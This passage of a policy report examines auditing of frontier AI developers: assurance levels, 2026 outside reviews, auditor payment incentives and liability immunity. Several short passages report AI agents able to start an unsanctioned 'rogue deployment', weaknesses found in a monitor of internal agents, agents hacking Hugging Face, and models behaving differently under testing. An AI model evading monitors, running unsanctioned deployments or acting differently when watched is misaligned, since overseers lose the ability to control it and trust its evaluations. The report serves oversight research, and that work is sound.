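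| AAL-3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Any system, record or employee, including the models' internal workings | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company kept to a limit even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

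An auditor could reach a limited conclusion about the cyber promise at AAL-1, but would rely mostly on the developer's account of its own testing. Checking the launch records and repeating some of the tests requires an AAL-2 audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For example, AAL-2 might apply to any company that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best in the world. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026. They were much less sure about the higher levels, suggesting early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to look for ways around the rules.

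Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A developer with $500 million in revenue could easily afford an AAL-2 audit. But the audit would cost at least as much as California's maximum fine for breaking the promise once, so the fine alone gives the developer little reason to pay for the audit.

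#### Why the auditor should look beyond the model

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen, all of which could affect an audit of the cyber promise.

The auditor might test the company's best-known chatbot while engineers use an internal model with fewer restrictions and access to more systems. The company might also change the chatbot after the test, perhaps by letting it run its own code, so that the results no longer apply to the product people use. Components that seem safe separately could be dangerous together, such as a model that plans well and a tool that can send commands to other computers. The company might also protect its public product carefully but store the model weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied them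 could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor checked.

Auditing the whole organization reduces these errors but requires more time and access. Testing a single product may be enough to check a narrow promise about it, but to check a promise about catastrophic risk, the auditor needs to know which models the company has, who can use them and who can stop a launch.

### What outside reviewers have found

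Most outside reviews before 2026 examined models more than companies. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's models, and outsiders had reviewed the safety work behind OpenAI's gpt-oss model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

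#### A survey that showed less than it seemed to

In the spring of 2026, METR looked at another Anthropic claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

METR obtained the survey questions and information about Anthropic's follow-up with employees. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it pointed out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely," which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent.

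Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR called that statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this. It based its view on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. The review illustrates what access adds, since readers of the public report could not have known about the unanswered question. Publication still depended on Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review but didn't use it or remove anything from the text.

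#### A pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

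The companies couldn't block the final report, but any of them could have left the project early without the public finding out. They could also remove non-public information about themselves. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report doesn't help a customer much in choosing the safest one.

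#### Working inside the company

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026). The paper describes this as the first "embedded assessment," in which outsiders get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own employees.

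The second followed the Hugging Face hack. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done, and published a 91-page analysis in August (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). When the first set of records proved too limited, they asked for a fuller one. But Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant computer systems.

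The investigators also had far too much material for people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. They ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An auditor who relies on a developer's model to investigate that developer should have people check a sample of the model's work, or repeat some of the analysis with a competitor's model.

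In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, and Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these promises as a response to public and political pressure. It is hard to tell how much the developers changed their safeguards because of what reviewers found. This would be easier to judge if companies published which recommendations they intend to adopt, as Charnock and colleagues want them to do.

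The 2026 reviews show that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer and find things its staff missed. But none of them was a compliance audit of a whole safety framework, which Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor in Illinois will have to check every promise in the framework, including routine ones about paperwork and committee meetings.

### What makes these audits difficult

#### Standards and people

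Auditors don't yet agree on how to test for many of the most serious risks, so two competent auditors could use different hacking tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers often limit what outside evaluators can see and give them very little time. They argue that much of the knowledge needed to design a good system of auditors doesn't exist yet, even though companies are already signing contracts with evaluators.

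Few organizations have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that might do compliance reviews. The largest accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its rules, but know little about frontier AI. Firms that evaluate AI models understand the technology but tend to lack experience in checking compliance. In a joint team, the accountants could trace who approved a launch and the AI specialists could judge the test results.

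Even a well-staffed review may not tell the public much. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm compares the company's documents with its framework, and the company announces only that a review took place. A customer couldn't tell from this whether the company had passed. Their most thorough version is an annual review in which the reviewers have access to technical systems and a summary of the results is published.

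#### Secrets and lawsuits

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or take them to a competitor. As in other industries, auditors can work on the company's computers in a supervised room, and their contracts can bar them from joining a competitor for a year. Some software also lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure methods that are possible and those companies use.

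Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on what had gone wrong. An AI developer that invites auditors in could also pay for evidence that its victims use in court, while a competitor that refuses has no such report to hand over. Staff may also tell auditors less if they think their answers could lead to a lawsuit or get them fired. A legal duty to hire an auditor, as in Illinois or the FRONTIER Act, would at least put competitors in the same position. Private interviews and whistleblower protection could make staff more willing to talk.

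#### Audits that go out of date

A developer might update its model several times between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest checking slow-changing things, such as who can stop a launch, once or twice a year, and doing extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software could monitor faster changes, such as someone switching off a safety filter.

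A yearly audit works reasonably well for the cyber promise because it reviews past conduct. If the developer saved its logs and model files, an auditor can check in December whether it tested a model in March. A customer who wants to know whether the current model is safe needs something more recent. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the model version and use the auditor examined, and require a new review after an update. That would prevent a company from advertising an old result for a new model, but it could create more work than auditors can handle. An automatic check for small updates and a full review for large ones would be more practical, though auditors would first have to agree on what counts as large.

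Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so a good result can overstate how safe they are.

### How California could build up its auditors

In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, but say the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

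Singer and colleagues point out that California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort reports of AI incidents. Both decisions have to come before an audit because they affect what auditors can do. Detailed frameworks give auditors something definite to check, and officials who learn about more near misses can tell auditors which safeguards have failed elsewhere.

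California also needs organizations to do the checking. SB 813 lets the state approve them, but developers don't have to hire them, so a new firm can't be sure it will have any clients. California could pay for a few trial audits, or make an audit a condition of selling AI to state agencies. Connecticut is starting with a pilot program for up to five verification organizations. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web, so officials there can call on them without waiting for a private market to grow.

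Trial audits would be especially useful before Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. If an auditor discovers in 2027 that a developer doesn't save its test logs, the developer can start saving them before the first compulsory audit. An auditor who first discovers the problem during that audit may be unable to say whether the company complied.

### Which promises auditors can check now

Auditors can already check promises about specific actions that leave a record. They are much less able to check promises about the level of risk or about things a company might hide.

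| Promise | How well an auditor could check it now | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report by a set date | Very well, even without access | None, if the promise defines "release" |
| Run a named test before each launch | Well | Getting a complete list of models |
| Let only staff who need model weights access them | Fairly well | Access rights can change after the visit |
| Monitor internal AI agents | Partly | A short visit covers only part of the system |
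| Keep the risk of catastrophe below a threshold | Poorly | Tests can't measure the risk reliably |
| Never secretly train a model above a set size | Poorly | The auditor would need at least AAL-3 |

The promise to keep risk below a threshold is the most important of these for public safety. An auditor can check whether the company ran its tests and acted on the results, and can criticize a weak argument, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. But nobody can yet estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe precisely enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100. Whether a company was fined for exceeding such a threshold would therefore depend largely on which expert the court believed.

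Some promises are easy to check only if the company is honest. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An auditor could compare the date the model was ready with the date researchers first used it for that purpose. This would catch a team that forgot the rule or started early without telling management. But Anthropic keeps those records, so an auditor would need much deeper access to rule out the company hiding early use.

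## Do auditors report honestly when the audited company pays them?

An auditor that discovers a developer skipped a biological-weapons test still has to report it, and that developer usually pays the auditor. Under most of the schemes described so far, the developer also chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer that would, if satisfied, keep the same auditor for five years. A harsh report in the first year wouldn't change that year's fee, but it could cost the auditor the other $8 million. The auditor could protect this income without taking a bribe or telling an outright lie, by calling a missing test a "minor deviation" or never asking for the log that would reveal it.

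### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and sends the readings to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change who chose and paid these auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

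Everyone involved already distrusted the old system. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would have cost most of them about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably making up readings, and the regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one or fire a strict one. They paid these auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit.

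The researchers also had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. The staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Audits were unreliable under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but when colleges repeated the checks, they found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

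Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The false reports therefore depended heavily on incentives and could be reduced without replacing the dishonest auditors.

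Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. It often threatened to close plants that polluted at more than ten times the limit, or to cut off their power, but it was much more lenient with smaller violations. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior at plants that risked severe penalties. An honest audit might likewise do little to change the behavior of a frontier developer that expects a $1 million fine.

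The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random. Two years may also be too short to reveal whether auditors and the colleges would start colluding. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and that share didn't clearly differ between the two systems.

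Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The United States might have five very large AI developers and three auditors qualified to assess them. Losing one client would then matter far more to an auditor, so it would be more important to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Someone else has to make the choice, but it doesn't have to be random.

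Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but they think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, since an auditor might spend months learning how a developer trains and monitors its models.

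The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI audits. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney's emissions with the same equipment, but no instrument measures whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A second auditor could still recheck the facts in a compliance audit, such as the dates in the test logs.

For an adequacy assessment, a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could do harm, because each auditor would try to guess what the other would say. A reviewer could instead check whether the first auditor examined the evidence it cited and explained its conclusions. The under secretary of commerce could use the FRONTIER Act's extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but the bill sets no minimum number of these checks and doesn't require a different auditor to do them.

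### What happened when bond issuers started paying

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging the investors who read its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its competitor Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

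Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. Afterward, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at the time. In the published paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that the ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or came from less creditworthy companies. A general change in the bond market wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

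However, a higher rating isn't necessarily dishonest. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. It attributes this to companies sharing more confidential information with agencies they had hired. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither payment model was consistently stricter or more accurate. Standard & Poor's, which issuers pay, did better than an agency paid by investors. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than that agency and no more accurate.

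The bond evidence is therefore a weaker argument against company payment than the Gujarat experiment, where researchers could compare each report with a fresh measurement. The bond evidence also raises the possibility that a developer would tell more to an auditor it had chosen. But Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act give auditors a legal right to the information they need, so auditors would have access even if developers didn't choose them.

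### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding much of its debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. The act also restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits.

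Congress still lets companies hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

AI developers could also buy safety advice from the firm that audits them. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor from having a "financial interest" in the developer but doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether a $10 million consulting contract counts. A list of services that auditors can't sell to the companies they audit, like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, would be clearer.

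### Whether auditors should answer for bad audits

Changing who pays removes one reason to write a lenient report. Lawmakers could also penalize auditors for careless reports by letting people sue them or by taking away their licenses.

#### Lawsuits by people who relied on the report

A hospital might buy an AI system because an auditor reported that the developer had run all the tests it promised. If the developer had skipped a test, the auditor never looked at the logs, and the system then failed in a way that test would have caught, the hospital could argue that it had relied on a careless report.

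Courts have long worried about how far auditors' liability could spread. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a company that had lent money to a rubber importer sued the accountants who had approved the importer's books when it was insolvent. The court refused to make the accountants pay the lender for carelessness, partly because an unlimited number of people might rely on a published audit. It did let the lender pursue a fraud claim.

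Requiring victims to show that they relied on the audit also works poorly for catastrophes. If an AI agent shuts down a city's water supply, most of the victims will never have heard of the audit. The law would have to let them sue without having read it, which would expose the auditor to even larger claims.

#### Loss of license

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing to discipline independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's license on finding that models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the models failed because the developer did not make the fix.

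That exception rewards an IVO for putting bad news in writing. It might also encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, in case one proves to be real. The requirement to recommend adequate fixes should limit this, since a long list of vague worries wouldn't satisfy it.

The license is central to supporters' case. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects IVOs to do rigorous work because they could otherwise lose their license. Fathom also praises the power to revoke licenses. King adds that developers will avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. In Gujarat, however, competition on price pushed audit fees too low to pay for real audits.

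Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator could also ban auditors for false reports, but false reports were still common. The threat did little to deter them because hardly anyone rechecked the readings. The threat of revocation may be even weaker in AI if there are only three IVOs, since banning one would leave its clients without an assessor. Arthur Andersen's collapse similarly reduced the five largest accounting firms to four.

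#### Immunity under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Suppose an IVO saves time by copying a developer's summary of its hacking tests without opening the logs, which would have shown that the tests never ran. The model later attacks a hospital network, killing 60 patients and causing $2 billion in damage.

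The hospital couldn't recover any of the $2 billion from the IVO, because the bill allows suits only for death or serious physical injury. The patients' families could sue, but only in federal court, and they would have to prove that the IVO's willful misconduct caused the deaths.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit. An IVO that only wanted to save time could argue that it had no wrongful purpose.

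The families would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. They couldn't demand the IVO's emails until the judge had considered any request to dismiss the case. They might lose at that stage, because they would have to allege deliberate wrongdoing using little more than a redacted public report. The IVO would also win automatically if it had followed the bill's requirements and the under secretary's rules and guidance.

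The developer would have no such immunity, so the families and the hospital could still sue it. The immunity also wouldn't cover yearly compliance auditors that aren't licensed as IVOs. The IVO in the example would probably lose its license. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't set a fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, though it does set fines for developers that do so. Other federal laws against lying to the government might cover the IVO's conduct.

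#### The cases for and against immunity

The main argument for immunity is that nobody would take the work without it. An IVO might earn $3 million for an assessment, while a catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage. If a court held the IVO responsible for just 1 percent of a $1 billion loss, it would owe $10 million, more than three times its fee. Victims would have even more reason to pursue the IVO if the developer had gone bankrupt. Careful firms might stay away, leaving the work to firms with few assets to lose.

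But existing audits and reviews suggest that auditors could accept some liability. Accounting firms audit companies far larger than themselves, even though investors can sue over a bad audit, and METR has reviewed frontier developers without any special immunity. This evidence is not conclusive, because insurers have decades of data on accounting failures and almost none on AI catastrophes, and METR's reviews don't carry the legal weight of an IVO's assessment.

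The bill's immunity is also broader than this argument requires. It protects reckless IVOs as well as careless ones, and it covers even small claims that an IVO could easily pay. Congress could allow lawsuits for gross negligence and cap the damages at, say, ten times the fee. The IVO in the example would then owe at most $30 million. That would cover little of the victims' losses in a $2 billion disaster, but it would make skipping the logs much more expensive for the IVO than opening them.

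### Rules for choosing and paying auditors

California's SB 813 lets a developer pay its IVO "reasonable market rates" as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to CalMatters' copy of the law. The FRONTIER Act similarly bars result-based pay for compliance auditors, but it leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the under secretary. King expects each developer to choose its own IVO.

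These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing an auditor that writes a critical one. Paying auditors the market rate doesn't guarantee honest reports either. In Gujarat, that rate was too low to cover the required measurements.

| Rule | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays, but not according to the result | Bonuses for clean reports | The auditor still wants the company to rehire it |
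| All developers pay into a common fund | Haggling over the fee | A company that chooses its auditor can still pick a lenient one |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Officials could choose badly or play favorites |
| Companies must change auditors every few years | Long, comfortable relationships | A lenient reputation still attracts the next client |
| The government pays for and chooses the auditor | Financial dependence on the company | Budget cuts and political pressure |

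Rotating auditors looks like a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its auditors still filed false reports. Rotation would work better if a regulator chose the next auditor, because a reputation for leniency would no longer bring in clients.

Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them to developers would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could raise that fee to cover audits too. The under secretary could then check for conflicts of interest, assign each developer an IVO for three years, and pay a second IVO to recheck part of the work. Developers might object to sharing their secrets with an IVO they didn't choose, so they could have the right to reject one for a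 specific reason, such as its work for a competitor.

The bill doesn't go that far, but it would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. Germer thinks the bill still lacks "truly independent verification."

Payment rules also can't remove an auditor's personal interests. King hopes engineers who used to work at major AI companies will join the IVOs. They would bring badly needed skills, but an engineer who still owned $5 million of a developer's shares could lose money by reporting a serious problem. The under secretary's conflict rules could require such engineers to sell their shares and wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they had assessed.

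## Does protection from lawsuits make developers less careful?

A developer that nobody can sue over a disaster has less reason to spend money preventing one. Supporters of giving legal protection to developers that pass an audit can accept this and still think the policy would make AI safer, because the audit would require precautions that developers haven't taken under the threat of lawsuits. Opponents expect developers to take the precautions the audit requires and drop any others. Which side is right depends on how much care the threat of lawsuits produces now and how much the audit demands.

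### Lawsuits, safety rules or both

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), gives the standard account of when lawsuits control a risk better than safety rules do. It identifies four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than officials do. They also tend to cost less to run, since courts act only after someone gets hurt. Safety rules work better when the harm would bankrupt the company or when victims couldn't trace the harm to its source.

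Frontier AI has features of both. Developers usually know the most about their models, but a catastrophe could bankrupt them and be hard to trace.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for everyone is the one that minimizes

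x + p(x) × h

But the company has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability q. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm, so it spends too little on safety. A regulator can require more spending, but it doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. Safe companies then spend too much and dangerous ones too little.

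Combining a safety standard with liability often works best. The standard sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. A regulator acting alone should make every company spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability lowers the best minimum to $70 if each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of facing a suit, because most companies will then spend more than $70 to avoid paying damages. If each company has only $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of facing a suit, lawsuits add nothing, and the best minimum is again $86.12.

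Unlike Shavell's combination, a safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits once it meets the standard. If a legislature set the minimum at $70 and protected everyone who met it, no company would have a financial reason to spend more. An audit that replaces lawsuits therefore has to be stricter than one that works alongside them.

### When a certificate raises or lowers care

Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million on better monitoring, which would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. The monitoring prevents $20 million in losses on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer that can pay only $500 million in damages saves itself just $5 million, even if victims always sue and win, so it skips the monitoring. A developer would have to be able to pay at least $1 billion in damages to break even.

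Now suppose a state offers complete protection to developers that pass a $1 million audit, and the audit requires the monitoring. Getting certified costs $11 million in total but removes all of the developer's expected damages. A developer that can pay $800 million expects to owe $16 million without the monitoring, so it gets certified. One that can pay only $500 million expects to owe $10 million, so it does not.

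The audit might also leave out a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a $2 million program to reward outsiders for reporting flaws would cut the chance of the loss by another half a percentage point, whether or not the developer bought the monitoring. The program would save $10 million on average, and all the developers in the table below would pay for it while victims could sue them. Once certified, they would drop it unless the audit required it.

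The table shows the chance of the $2 billion loss under three possible audits. The weak audit requires only a $500,000 test that does not reduce the risk.

| What the developer can pay | No certificate on offer | Weak audit | Audit requires monitoring only | Audit requires monitoring and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% (declines) | 1.5% (declines) |
| $800 million | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
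| $2 billion | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

The audit that requires only monitoring makes the $800 million developer safer. It makes the $2 billion developer more dangerous, because that developer was already paying for both precautions to avoid losing its $2 billion. The audit that requires both precautions doesn't make any developer less careful, but the poorest developer still declines it. A law that made this audit compulsory could cover that developer too.

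An outdated audit could be as harmful as a weak one. If attackers had learned to evade the monitoring, certified developers would spend $10 million on it for no benefit and still drop the rewards. A strict audit also becomes a weak one if the auditor takes the developer's word for everything.

Whether a developer can pay also depends on the size of the harm. Complete protection might make a rich developer much less careful about a $2 billion hack, which it could pay for. It would have much less effect on the developer's care about a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, because ordinary lawsuits do little to deter those anyway, which is why Weil proposes punitive damages. In terms of care alone, the case for a safe harbor is therefore stronger for catastrophes than for accidents a developer could pay for.

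The table assumes that developers pay whenever the loss happens. Under negligence, a developer that took both precautions would owe nothing. The $800 million developer would then spend $12 million on both, because buying only the reward program would cost it $14 million, including expected damages. It would be careful without a certificate, as long as it trusted the court to recognize good care. A certificate is more useful when developers can't predict what a court will consider reasonable, which is supporters' main complaint about the current law.

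### Small planes after 1994

In 1994 Congress protected the makers of small aircraft from product liability suits over planes more than 18 years old. The protection applied immediately to about 65 percent of the small planes in the United States, and to others as they turned 18. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) tests whether accidents became more common after the change.

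They followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, comparing planes on either side of the age limit before and after the law, and allowing for differences between aircraft models. Once a plane's maker could no longer be sued, the plane's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent. The researchers found no drop when they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, which suggests that a plane's turning 18 wasn't itself the cause. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok puts the final paper's estimate at 13.6 percent.

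The explanation seems to be that pilots and owners became more careful once they or their families could no longer collect damages from the manufacturer. For example, they flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal.

This is good evidence that protecting a manufacturer can make its customers more careful, but it doesn't show how protection affects the manufacturer's own care. The makers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. An AI developer keeps updating its models and can cut its safety spending soon after it gets a certificate. Some of its customers might respond as the pilots did. For example, a hospital that couldn't sue over a faulty diagnostic tool might test it more thoroughly before using it. But people who never chose to use the model, such as the victims of a chemical attack, could do very little to protect themselves.

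Lawsuits may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that makers' liability costs rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. People kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25 to 35 percent. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

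Aging is less of a problem for AI, because developers replace their models within months. The homebuilt planes are a closer comparison. If liability made the leading American models much more expensive, some customers might switch to models from developers that American courts can't easily reach.

Results for the whole economy are also mixed. Rubin and Shepherd studied state laws that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 and linked them to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people took more care. But one type of reform, which changed how courts treat payments that victims receive from other sources, was linked to more deaths. Because the total covers so many activities, it is weak evidence about any particular industry, and weaker still about a company whose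 product could harm thousands of strangers at once.

### Doctors and malpractice suits

Medicine offers more direct evidence about the people the law is trying to make more careful. Many states have capped what patients can win for pain and suffering, so researchers can check whether doctors made more mistakes afterward.

Most studies of medical malpractice find that the risk of lawsuits has little effect on care. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk is linked to better care. Of the 20 that looked at patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

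*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warned that combining subtle legal changes with other measures, such as insurance premiums, may have hidden a real effect. It also noted that doctors often don't understand the law or respond to actual differences in their legal risk. Frontier developers might respond more, because they employ lawyers to follow legal changes.

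*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), one of the stronger studies on the other side, linked damage caps to more preventable injuries in hospitals. According to the online legal journal Jotwell's review of an earlier draft, the researchers compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that didn't, and found that preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent in the states with caps. The increase was gradual, and most of the extra mistakes weren't serious enough to kill anyone, so studies that count only deaths, or that stop soon after the law changes, could miss it.

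The Jotwell review also explains why lawsuits might have little effect on doctors. Only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue, insurance usually pays the damages, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on that doctor's own record. Large awards would affect a developer much more if it paid them itself. If the damage caps did make insured doctors less careful, complete protection could have a larger effect on an AI company. But it would be a mistake to apply the 10 to 15 percent figure to AI, since doctors and AI companies face very different risks.

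#### Changing what the law expects

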